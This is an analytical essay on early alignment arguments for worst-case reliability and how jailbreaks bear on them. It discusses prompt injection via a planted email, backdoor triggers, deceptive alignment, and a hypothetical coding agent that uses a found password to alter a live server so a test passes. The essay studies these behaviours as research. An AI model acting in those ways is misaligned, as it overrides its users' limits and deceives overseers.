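# Early worries about worst-case reliability in machine-learning alignment, and the evidence from jailbreaks

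## Background: average performance, worst cases and jailbreaks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. Between 2016 and 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and several colleagues argued in papers and blog posts that ordinary machine learning produces systems that do well on average, but that this is not enough. A powerful system could still cause irreversible damage on some rare input, and the usual tests would not reveal the danger beforehand. The group discussed ways to find such inputs and train systems not to fail on them.

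Early writers on worst-case reliability had little evidence to test their argument against. Chat assistants based on language models have since come into everyday use, and users and professional testers keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that make the assistants give help their developers trained them to refuse. Jailbreaks are the obvious evidence for testing the early argument, although a failure that an attacker provokes is not quite what the early texts described.

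### Good on average

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers collect examples, such as a hundred thousand photographs of handwritten postcodes, each labelled with the correct digits. The model processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, and the training program adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the average penalty. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times. The developers then test the finished model on examples they held back from training. If it scores 99.99 per cent, it will misread about one postcode in ten thousand, as long as future envelopes look like the ones in the collection.

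If L(x) is the penalty on input x, training lowers the mean of L(x) over inputs from some source. Worst-case performance is the maximum of L(x) over every input the model could receive. A rare input has little effect on the mean. If total failure has a penalty of 1 and the input appears once in a million, failing on it adds 0.000001 to the mean, so correcting the failure would barely lower the mean. Often the training set contains no such input, and then the mean doesn't measure how the model performs on it.

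For postcodes, a good average is enough. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in a presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, call this the low-stakes regime, in which no single action is catastrophic. In their high-stakes regime, some outcomes are catastrophically bad and the worst case matters. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A car that did this once in years of otherwise excellent driving would still have an excellent average, despite its terrible worst case.

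A clean training record is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, assumes that a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, independently of the other steps, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. If the model then completes n training steps without a bad one, the estimate of p follows a Beta(n + 1, 1) distribution, which favours high values, and the chance of at least one bad step among the next m is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean steps, that chance is about 1 per cent over the next ten thousand steps, about 50 per cent over the next million, and about 99 per cent over the next hundred million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption about p conservative, and a developer with good reason to think failures very rare would get lower figures.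 But the reassurance from a clean record depends on deployment being short compared with training, a condition Hubinger considers hard to satisfy.

The calculation also assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same source as inputs in training. Often they don't, a problem called distributional shift. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a fictional robot that learns to clean offices, using strategies that might be dangerous on a factory floor. They worry most about a system that makes bad decisions in the new setting without any sign that the setting is unfamiliar.

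Daniel Ziegler, the first author of the NeurIPS presentation, divides the alignment problem into two parts in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), and credits the division to Christiano. One part is keeping rare catastrophes to a minimum. The other is the difficulty of oversight, since a person often can't tell whether a system's action was good and so can't supply a useful training signal. The early texts deal with both.

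### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the word or fragment that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, such as a recipe, a court judgment or a string of insults. It does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them.

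Turning a language model into an assistant takes a further round of training, based on judgments of its answers. People, or another model following written guidelines, compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. From many such comparisons, developers can train a reward model, which predicts how a judge would score a new answer. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the language model more likely to give answers with high predicted scores. Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out the general idea as a direction for research in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018). They proposed learning the reward from users because users understand what they want only implicitly, which makes it hard to write down as a formula.

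Models learn to refuse requests through the same process. The developers include requests they want the model to refuse, the judges prefer answers that decline, and the model learns to decline such requests more often. The developers also have to include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, because an assistant that refuses those is of little use. How the model responds to an unfamiliar request depends on how its training on other requests generalizes, since nobody programs a rule that classifies every possible request. That training improved only the model's average performance on the requests the developers thought to include. A model can therefore have a high refusal rate on a test set and still comply when a request is worded unusually.

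Many developers add a safeguard classifier as a last layer of protection. This is a separate model that screens users' messages or the assistant's replies and blocks what looks harmful. Anyone seeking forbidden help must then get past both the classifier and the assistant's own training. Test results for the model alone can therefore differ from results for the whole product. An attack that works on the model alone may fail on the product, so a product can resist attacks well even if the model inside it is easy to jailbreak.

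### Adversarial examples, red teams and jailbreaks

Image recognition provides the classic example of a large gap between average and worst-case performance. A classifier may correctly label a photograph of a cat, then label it a toaster after carefully chosen changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Random changes of the same size seldom have this effect, so testers can easily miss the problem if they only sample ordinary photographs, even blurred or grainy ones, instead of searching for adversarial examples. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example must closely resemble a normal input. Writers on alignment often use the term more broadly for any input that makes the system misbehave, however strange it looks.

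A red team is a group of people or programs that searches for a system's failures. The term comes from military exercises in which some of the staff play the enemy. A supermarket about to launch a recipe chatbot might have five employees spend a week trying to make it suggest peanut sauce to a customer who has mentioned a nut allergy. The employees report each success to the developers, who can train the chatbot on it. Repeatedly searching for failures and training on them is called adversarial training.

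A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. It is an adversarial example in the broad sense. Suppose a school configures an AI maths tutor to explain methods but not to give final answers to homework questions. A pupil who finds a wording that gets it to give the answer has found a jailbreak. If the same trick also works on the school's chemistry and French tutors, and for any question, the pupil has something close to a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, uses the term in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* for a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. It reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

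A record without failures is even less reassuring when people are trying to make the model fail. Hubinger's formula treats inputs as independent draws from a fixed source, but a person looking for a jailbreak uses each answer to choose the next input. In an afternoon, they may find an input that ordinary users would hit once in a billion conversations, and it stops being rare once it circulates.

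### The texts of 2016 to 2019

Christiano's posts concern what he calls prosaic AI, meaning systems that match human abilities but are built with roughly the learning methods already in use, without new insight into how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the problem of aligning such systems. If the first program able to run a company's accounts unaided were a much larger version of a network that engineers can already build, getting it to keep honest books would be a prosaic alignment problem. The assumption that AI would be built this way seemed debatable in 2016 but has since become a common starting point. For example, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) examines how hard it would be to fine-tune a general AI system built on a pretrained model.

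Most of the early texts are short, and several are blog posts that their author later reworked.

- March 2016: informed oversight. The problem is how to judge a system that may have used facts its judge lacks. A wiki page by jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, last edited on 24 March, states it formally and points to a post by Christiano on the same subject.
- May 2016: "Learning with catastrophes" and "Red teams", both by Christiano. The first, dated 28 May, gives a general model of failures that must not happen even once. The second goes further into adversarial training.
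- June 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, John Schulman of OpenAI and Christiano, then at Berkeley. It lists five research problems, distributional shift among them.
- February 2018: "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", by Christiano. He claimed no novelty for it and presented it as an outsider's view of three existing lines of work: adversarial training, transparency (understanding a model from its internal computation) and verification (proving that no input makes a system misbehave).
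- 2019: revisions. Christiano updated the 2018 post under the title "Worst-case guarantees" and published a new account of informed oversight.
- September 2019: Evan Hubinger's post on relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary may describe a dangerous situation without having to construct it. Hubinger did the work at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. The month comes from the code repository that he opened as evhub (2019), in *relaxed-adversarial-training*.

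Christiano wrote the earliest of these before he had finished his doctorate. Introducing a separate interview with him, Filan notes that he completed the doctorate, in learning theory, in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team. In that interview, Christiano defines alignment narrowly, calling a system aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do, so an honest mistake does not count as misalignment.

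Amodei and colleagues thought that a productive discussion of accidents didn't need to mention superintelligent machines, and that mentioning them was likely to make it speculative. Olah wrote, when announcing the paper on 22 June 2016, that safety concerns needed grounding in real machine-learning research. Christiano looked further ahead in his posts, to systems whose harmful actions might seem harmless to a human judge.

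None of these authors had a deployed chat assistant like today's to study; ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after Hubinger's post. The recent advances that Amodei and colleagues cite are in computer vision, video games, self-driving vehicles and the board game Go. They mention speech systems as an example of software that only makes recommendations to people and so has relatively little potential to cause harm. They saw greater danger in machines that directly control things like industrial processes. Nobody in this group was forecasting jailbreaks, so they should not be credited or blamed as if they had been. They made more general claims about what ordinary training leaves undone and which remedies might work, and those claims can now be tested on deployed systems.

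## The 2016–2019 argument for worst-case guarantees

In 2016 Christiano described a learning problem in which an agent must never cause a catastrophe, and a procedure that would solve it given unlimited computing power. In 2018 he argued that developers of powerful machine-learning systems would face a problem of this kind, and he reviewed the partial solutions he knew of.

### A model of catastrophes

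In *Learning with catastrophes*, an agent acts over a series of episodes, receiving observations and taking actions in each one. The full record of an episode is called a transcript, τ, and comes with a reward r between 0 and 1. For a self-driving car, an episode might be one trip. The transcript would contain the camera images and the steering and braking commands, and the reward might measure how promptly and smoothly the car arrived. The model also covers a program that labels photographs, which receives one observation and takes one action per episode.

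Christiano then adds an oracle that can determine whether any transcript is catastrophic. His example is a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcript. During training, the developers can consult the oracle about transcripts from invented situations as well as real ones, so training can begin before the car has driven on real roads. On the road, the car can't consult the oracle, because no analyst has time to review each action before the car takes it. If a real trip ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the training method has failed.

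Two numbers describe how good a training method is: the probability of a catastrophe, and the total reward if no catastrophe happens. Keeping them separate prevents enough pleasant trips from offsetting a pedestrian's death, as they could if a catastrophe were just a large negative reward. Because the first number is still a probability, a method that fails in one run in a thousand can be compared with one that fails in one run in a million.

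Christiano also relaxes the usual standard for reward. In reinforcement learning, the goal is normally to do as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in some class. He asks the agent to do only as well as the best of those policies that never make a catastrophic decision. If the fastest way of driving involves running a red light once a decade, the car doesn't have to match that speed.

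The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. If a tester feeds the car a perfect forgery of an empty motorway while it is driving through a village, the oracle could reasonably conclude that no driver would have done better. A person can serve as the oracle for a weak system, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than the system in training and had a solution to informed oversight.

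The model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, called this assumption "somewhat strong" in a comment on the post. If the oracle judges only by outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, then for every disaster, some environment causes it regardless of what the agent does, so no policy is safe. Avoiding this requires either limiting the environment or having the oracle judge the agent's decisions. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano's two conditions already make the oracle judge decisions. Shah answered that this changes the aim, since the agent then avoids only catastrophes it could have foreseen. He wanted the post to state that the oracle must have this property.

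Shah also doubted that developers needed to aim explicitly at avoiding catastrophes. He thought that a corrigible agent, one that helps people notice and correct its mistakes, would know enough to avoid them in practice. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that ordinary training might produce an agent that only looks corrigible on the training inputs and pursues an unintended goal once deployed. On that reading, worst-case training is part of making an agent corrigible, and Shah agreed that this made much more sense.

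### Hardening, and why it is too slow

Given unlimited calls to the oracle, Christiano showed how to "harden" any online learning algorithm, which is an algorithm that keeps updating as examples arrive. Before each real episode, the developers do the following:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic transcript, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
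3. If the oracle finds none, let the real episode begin.

A lift controller that reads four on/off sensors has 16 possible inputs. Suppose it opens the doors between floors on two of them. The search finds one of the two, and the developers train the controller on it. The search then starts again from the beginning, because the training may have changed the controller's behaviour on other inputs. Eventually the search goes through all 16 inputs without finding a failure, and the lift can go into service.

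The procedure ends because it returns to step 1 only after the agent makes a mistake, and a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes. Christiano's limit on mistakes is the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. If that learning takes 500 corrections and the agent will run for 200 episodes, the developers add at most 700 transcripts to the training data.

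Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, explains why limiting the number of mistakes isn't enough by itself. Learning theory can often prove that a learner won't make too many mistakes in total, but it provides little information about when they will happen. A learner may remain ignorant of some situation for years without harm until the situation arises, perhaps at the worst possible moment. Hardening makes the agent commit its catastrophic mistakes in practice runs, where they do no harm.

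The search in step 1 quickly becomes too large to finish. Thirty sensors would give the lift controller about a billion inputs, and a hundred would give about 10^30. A language model has far more possible inputs. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts exactly 100 tokens long. A computer that checked a billion billion prompts every second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10^34 of them. Ten user messages of that length in one conversation allow about 10^4,699 combinations. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random would also need many runs on each combination.

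The search can stop as soon as it finds a failure, but it can clear the agent for an episode only after checking every possibility without finding one. The example with 200 episodes therefore requires at least 200 complete searches. Christiano called the exponential search the big problem with the algorithm. The most obvious substitute he suggested was a second agent trained to look for catastrophes, which is a form of adversarial training.

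Someone who can guess roughly where the catastrophes are can replace the exhaustive search with sampling. *Online Learning 2* develops an idea of this kind from Jessica Taylor. A learner has a set of candidate policies and an exploration phase in which catastrophes do no harm, for instance because they are simulated. It must then choose a policy that earns a good reward and almost always avoids catastrophe. If the learner explores only with inputs as they occur in deployment, it needs a huge number of trials, because dangerous inputs are rare and its developers will tolerate only a tiny risk.

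In Taylor's version, the learner draws its inputs from a guess about which ones are dangerous for each policy. The guess needs only "a grain of truth", meaning that it must give every dangerous input at least 1/a of its true share, for some known number a. If a is 100 and a driving policy fails only at wet level crossings at dusk, then at least one in a hundred inputs drawn for that policy must be such a crossing. The number of trials then depends on a, which may be modest, instead of on the tiny tolerated risk.

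*Online Learning 2* says these conditions seem very tricky to meet. Developers no longer have to search everywhere, but they must know a good deal about where to look. A guess that has a grain of truth for every policy may be very hard to find, and developers may not know what the deployment inputs will be. The method also fails if a system can escape from its simulation during exploration.

### The argument of 2018

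The model shows what avoiding catastrophes would involve. It doesn't show that anyone building AI has to do it. Christiano's reasons for thinking so, in the 2018 post on worst-case performance, come down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a powerful system fails catastrophically, it may quickly do irreversible damage.
2. Good average performance on the training inputs leaves room for rare failures.
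3. Deployment will reach inputs that testing did not.
4. Developers therefore need some assurance, covering all the inputs the system could meet, that it will never fail too badly.

Christiano ranked the difficulty of optimizing worst-case performance, combined with "an unlucky empirical situation", among the most likely reasons that prosaic alignment might be impossible. He wrote that if nobody could solve the problem, that would seriously call into question whether aligned machine learning was feasible. He also meant the same post to explain why he had hope.

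Christiano wrote that powerful systems "may be able to" cause irreversible damage. In an online discussion of his research plans with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic alignment researcher, and others, he defined a catastrophic failure as one from which people can never recover, even if it happens in the laboratory. People can recover from most errors. When a model starts to do badly because circumstances have changed, its developers can retrain it on the new inputs. A trading program that loses a fortune in a minute does lasting harm, but its owners can still switch it off and train a better one. The hard case is a failure in which the model dismantles the mechanism that was supposed to correct it.

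The first premise is therefore true of high-stakes uses of AI and false of low-stakes ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this distinction. The paper concerns AI systems trained through debate, in which two systems argue before a judge, and it accepts that some proportion of their outputs will be bad. Continuous training can keep that proportion below a limit during deployment, which might be enough where a few mistakes are acceptable. In such settings, as in reading postcodes, Christiano's argument gives no reason to require more than good average performance.

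A good average can hide rare failures, but whether capable systems have such failures is an empirical question. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, cites work showing that language models and even superhuman game-playing systems were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Many people in AI safety had assumed that systems would automatically become robust as they became more capable. FAR.AI's researchers thought robustness might keep lagging behind average performance. Losing a board game is not a catastrophe, and someone had to search for the winning strategy. But the game-playing result shows that a system can be better than any human on average and still have serious weaknesses, which is all the premise requires.

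Yudkowsky expected such weaknesses to be everywhere. He thought gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters that trains a neural network, leaves "weird squiggles" in what the network learns, where inputs that look typical get the wrong response. He did not believe any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

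Christiano also argued that a model can avoid catastrophe without exactly matching what people want. He hoped for a model that stays very far from doing anything irreversible. For example, a gardening robot could be wrong about many details of pruning roses and still never leave the garden. If staying in the garden is an easy requirement to meet, many different models will meet it on every input, and training only has to find one that also prunes well.

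Another participant doubted that anyone could separate avoiding catastrophe from the rest of an ambitious task in this way. If an AI system is helping to prevent a nuclear war, all its reasoning is partly about avoiding catastrophe. Splitting the task into many small decisions helps only if the errors are independent, and a system with a mistaken picture of the world will probably get many decisions wrong at once. This seems to me the most serious challenge to Christiano's optimism, because the systems that most need a wide margin do work where the margin is hard to identify.

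Christiano illustrated the limits of testing by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 25th failure would then take just over a year to find, and a thousandfold increase in computing power would let testers find only about ten more. Because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, he thought deployment would inevitably expose many types of failure that testers could not find. The doubling is hypothetical, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also describes how finding even one catastrophic input can take a prohibitive amount of computation when such inputs are extremely rare.

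This premise holds only if the inputs in deployment differ from the tested ones in ways that affect the model's behaviour. The figure of 10^470 prompts does not show that they do, because nearly all those prompts are gibberish and a deployed model will meet only a minute fraction of them, just as its testers did. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives one reason to expect such differences. The world varies in so many respects at once that it has exponentially many unusual combinations. If each one causes its own kind of trouble, engineers can spend millions of hours fixing a self-driving car's problems as they come up and hardly reduce the total. This conclusion assumes that the problems are unrelated. Engineers can make faster progress if training on one failure also corrects a thousand similar ones, and only experiments can show how far corrections spread.

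A model might also behave differently in deployment for strategic reasons. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considers a model close to human-level ability that learns from its inputs what its training rewards. It might then act as though it were aligned so that training does not change its real objective. Such a model would fail mostly outside the tests, so a clean test record would be very weak evidence of reliability. In 2019 this was a theoretical concern, but the ordinary premise that the world is more varied than any test does not assume strategic behavior.

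Christiano's 2019 revision explains why better supervision during training would not remove the problem. An agent may be disposed to misbehave under some condition that has not yet occurred, without currently planning to. The agent doesn't really "know" that it will misbehave, so an overseer who knows everything the agent knows would not know this either. The developers have to rule out the bad behaviour before they know which situations will arise.

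**Assurance over all inputs.** Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Developers would need a reason for confidence beyond good test results, but that reason might not have to cover every input or concern the model alone. Christiano's own catastrophe model measures a probability of failure, and *Online Learning 2* calls for a policy that "almost always" avoids catastrophe.

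*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard of this weaker kind. A safety case is a structured argument that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One way to make this argument is to show that the systems are totally unable to do so. If a model has no means of moving money, for instance, its developers needn't prove that no prompt would make it try to empty a bank account. An argument about the model's surroundings can thus provide some of the assurance that Christiano wanted from an argument about the model.

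Developers can also combine several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, and their misses are independent, all three miss only one in a billion. If they share a blind spot, the combined rate could stay at one in a thousand. A developer who relies on combined safeguards instead of a guarantee therefore has to show that they fail on different inputs.

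Rare failures are less reassuring when someone is looking for them. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes between reasons for assuming the worst, one of which is the presence of an opponent. If ten clever people check an unaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably come up with one they miss. People attacking a system can likewise search for the rare inputs that make it fail. Without an opponent, a low enough failure rate may be acceptable.

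Developers who can't trust one trained model have little reason to trust another to inspect it. Christiano's answer was that the inspector only needs to do well on average. Suppose it is searching for an input on which the model behaves malignly, and it botches one attempt in ten. Developers can repeat the test, and the inspector's errors do not make the model itself fail on a tenth of its inputs. He described turning an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one as the "magic" wanted from a solution.

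One reader objected that an inspector could do well on average over many models and still fail on the one that matters. Christiano replied that the developers would keep giving it that model to inspect, so an inspector that failed on it would not be doing well on average. He accepted that this works only if the inspector is capable of the task. He wrote that if there is no way to train a model that is certifiably free of malign behaviour, "then we are just screwed anyway".

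The 2018 argument therefore supports a conclusion weaker than a guarantee. If a system could do irreversible harm, its developers need grounds for thinking that catastrophe is much rarer than testing alone could show. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He hoped to eliminate malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal.

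### Shah's objection and Christiano's replies

When the 2018 post reappeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, Shah questioned whether its techniques could provide any guarantee. He agreed that better worst-case performance would be valuable and was glad to see research on it. But he argued that adversarial training would have to find every way an agent could fail, because a single missed failure could be catastrophic. An adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but he thought nobody would have a strong argument that it had.

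Shah doubted that verification by proof would work, because a proof needs a precise specification of what it should establish, and nobody can write a good specification of what people want. Christiano had suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification for a faster model. Shah thought this might work in theory but would take a great deal of computation, since most verification methods need fast, unlimited access to the specification. He expected transparency to add some safety without guaranteeing anything, because researchers probably can't show that their tools reveal every possible failure in a form they understand.

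Christiano responded to two of these points. He answered that a specification that takes somewhat more compute to run than the model should only somewhat increase the compute needed for verification. Shah agreed but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model did, and that the ratio would worsen in more complex environments. Christiano wasn't convinced that this was true in general. He argued that verification may add little if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is so hard that learning it takes up nearly all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that his own objection was not a clear obstacle.

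They also cleared up Shah's misreading of Christiano's argument about transparency, which Shah had thought assumed that AI systems would not generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano's narrower claim was that only the pressure to perform well in training makes a model intelligent, so any part of it that behaves intelligently must do something on the training inputs. Researchers can therefore look for the machinery behind a malign failure while the model handles ordinary data, even if the failure occurs on other inputs. Shah said that this made sense.

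Christiano did not reply in that thread to the main part of the objection, the complaint about adversarial training. His 2019 revision did more to change Shah's mind. In a newsletter about a year after it appeared, Shah wrote that he had been sceptical of the earlier version but was now "significantly more optimistic", mainly because the revision had resolved two confusions. He now saw verification as a way to supply relaxations, which make an adversary's search easier by letting it describe situations it cannot construct, rather than as an attempt to prove that an agent is beneficial. He also saw transparency tools as a way to help the overseer or the adversary, which could grow more capable along with the agent, rather than as a way to give human researchers a complete understanding of the agent.

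Shah still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, since adversarial training has to eliminate every vulnerability. He saw some hope because it only has to find the situations in which the agent is maliciously working against people. These might form a more natural category, which an adversary could identify without examining countless particular inputs. He called this an empirical question and hoped researchers would get data on it. He added that success in every observed case would not rule out a failure that only some future event would trigger.

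### Claims that later evidence can test

Neither Christiano nor Shah put a date or a numerical probability on these claims. They offered conditional judgments, such as what would follow if nobody solved the problem, and hopes for particular lines of research. Later evidence can show whether things have gone the way they leaned, but they made no forecasts that could be scored by a deadline. They also held some of the claims much more firmly than others.

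| Claim | Where it appears | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional machine learning cannot reliably avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions. | *Learning with catastrophes*, 2016 | Firm, qualified by "typically" |
| Adversarial training will not be enough on its own but can be combined with other techniques. | *Learning with catastrophes*, 2016 | A firm opinion on the first part, "fortunately it seems" on the second |
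| A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. | *Learning with catastrophes*, 2016 | A possibility, serious enough to rule out a human oracle |
| However hard developers test, some failures will probably escape them. | Christiano's 2018 post | "Likely", and "inevitable" for whole types of failure if finding each new one takes twice as long |
| Developers cannot eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures are less likely and may be avoidable. | Christiano's 2018 post | An opinion on benign failures, a tentative hope on malign ones |
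| Transparency has much better prospects of detecting malign failures than benign ones. | Christiano's 2018 post | A clear opinion, with a warning that the reasoning is "extremely subtle" |
| None of the three techniques faces a convincing deal-breaker, and together they may eventually succeed. | Christiano's 2018 post | "Plausible", though every approach "very difficult" |
| With enough model capacity and data, adversarial training would make image classifiers robust to small alterations. | Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky | "Probably", as the most reasonable guess at the time |
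| Situations in which an agent works against people are easier to identify than vulnerabilities in general. | Shah's comment on the 2019 revision | A hope, and an empirical question |

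## Malign and benign failures, and which kind a jailbreak is

Christiano hoped to prevent malign failures but expected benign ones to continue, so the implications of jailbreaks for his argument depend on which kind they are.

In his 2018 post, a failure is benign when a system performs poorly because it meets a novel situation it doesn't know how to handle. The system may behave erratically or end up serving an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system continues to behave competently but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. A delivery robot fails benignly if it stops in a snowstorm, or if a thief uses a fake street sign to send it to the wrong house. The failure is malign if the robot has learned to maximize the number of parcels marked as delivered and works out how to mark them without leaving the depot.

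Benign failures can still do great harm. Christiano compared them to physical or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which create openings for destructive conflict but don't systematically work against human values. He thought that in a high-stakes situation they might even threaten human survival, as human incompetence might. He considered malign failures an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology or situation, because they systematically favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail.

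### Why Christiano needed the distinction

Christiano wrote that focusing only on malign failures was important to his optimism. Ruling out benign failures would require a system that nothing could confuse, and no person or machine meets that standard. He thought malign failures were less likely and easier to detect by looking inside the model.

As in 2016, his optimism also depended on an overseer more capable than the model in training. Such an overseer could realistically recognize a malign failure from the input and output. The developers would then have the concrete goal of finding a model that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophically bad. Christiano suspected that AI safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

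He admitted that the line between the two kinds of failure is not always clear, and gave the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. Suppose such a system draws up hospital rotas, and about once in every hundred thousand rotas it mistakenly gives a top score to one the staff would hate. A manager who picked rotas at random would almost never pick one of these. But a program that compares a million rotas will find about ten, and because it takes the highest score, it will probably choose one. The prediction error alone would be benign, but the search makes the system competently pursue something nobody wants.

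Christiano hoped to distinguish malign from benign failures more sharply by aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour. He probably reasoned that a corrigible rota planner could make the same faulty predictions without the same result. It would show the staff the rota, point out its odd features and change it when they objected, so the error would remain an ordinary one. To fail malignly, the planner would have to hide the rota or resist the change, which is easier to distinguish from predicting badly. Christiano called this hope "highly speculative".

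### Five cases

To tell whether a particular failure is malign or benign, it helps to ask whose goal the failure serves and whether the model's intelligence serves that goal. The agents in the table are models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account.

| Case | Whose goal is served | Does the model's intelligence serve it? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions | The user's | Yes | Benign, though it looks partly malign |
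| Text planted by a third party redirects an agent | The third party's | Yes, after an initial confusion | Benign |
| A superhuman Go program loses to an odd strategy | The opponent's | No | Benign |
| An agent exceeds its permitted scope with no attacker present | The user's, or one the agent acquired in training | Usually | Benign if it misunderstood the limit, malign if it knowingly got around it |
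| A model behaves well until it sees a particular trigger | That of whoever planted the trigger, or one the model acquired in training | Often | Malign if the model competently pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

The Go program is the easiest to classify because it is still trying to win but misjudges the position. FAR.AI's researchers, who attacked the program, note in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that it struggles with positions that require careful counting. Its opponent benefits from this weakness, but the program doesn't use any of its skill to help the opponent.

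A jailbroken chatbot is harder to classify. When a pupil tricks the school's maths tutor into giving a final answer, the answer is probably correct and well explained. The tutor has done an excellent job for the pupil and performed poorly only by the school's standards. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent at maximum thinking effort. A jailbroken model that performs this well is competently serving a goal its developers didn't intend, which sounds like the definition of a malign failure.

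I would still call a jailbreak benign, because Christiano explicitly included behaviour that serves an external attacker in that category. He feared malign failures more because they all push towards the goals AI systems tend to have. Jailbreaks push in different directions depending on what the user wants, which might be homework answers, a rude poem or help with a fraud. Someone who wants help with a weapon could do enormous harm, but Christiano had this combination of a vulnerability and a dangerous technology in mind when he said benign failures could be serious.

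Planted text involves a different mistake. Someone asks an agent to summarize their inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it may be trying to do what its user wants but be mistaken about who is speaking. Willison's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted input. In his interview with Filan (2021), Christiano judged alignment by whether a system is trying to do what we want. By that standard, an agent that forwards the invoices because it thinks its user asked it to is incompetent but not misaligned.

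It is unclear how the same standard applies to the maths tutor, because the school and the pupil want different things. If "we" means the user, the tutor did what we wanted.

When an agent exceeds its scope without an attacker, the failure could be benign or malign, even if the agent's actions look the same from outside. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test and tells it to work only in one folder. The agent finds a password in an old file, logs in to the company's live server and changes a setting there, after which the test passes. It may have thought the server was part of the job, which would make the failure benign. Or it may have learned in training that passing tests matters more than staying inside folders, in which case it understood the limit and used its intelligence to get around it. To find out which, the company could remove the password and see whether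 the agent looks for another way in, or tell it to stop and see whether it does. An agent that had only misread its instructions should be easy to correct.

Classifying a trigger-dependent model's failure requires knowing who, if anyone, planted the behaviour and what the trigger makes the model do. If someone tampered with the training data so that a certain phrase makes the model leak customer records, the model serves that person, much as a jailbroken model serves the person who jailbroke it. Internally, however, it resembles a malign failure, because a competent bad behaviour lies dormant until the phrase appears. If nobody planted the behaviour, and the model learned to behave well only while it appears to be in training, the failure is malign in the full sense. Hubinger worried about this kind of model in 2019. If the trigger merely makes the model produce gibberish, the failure is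 benign.

### Jailbreaks as confirmation of the worry

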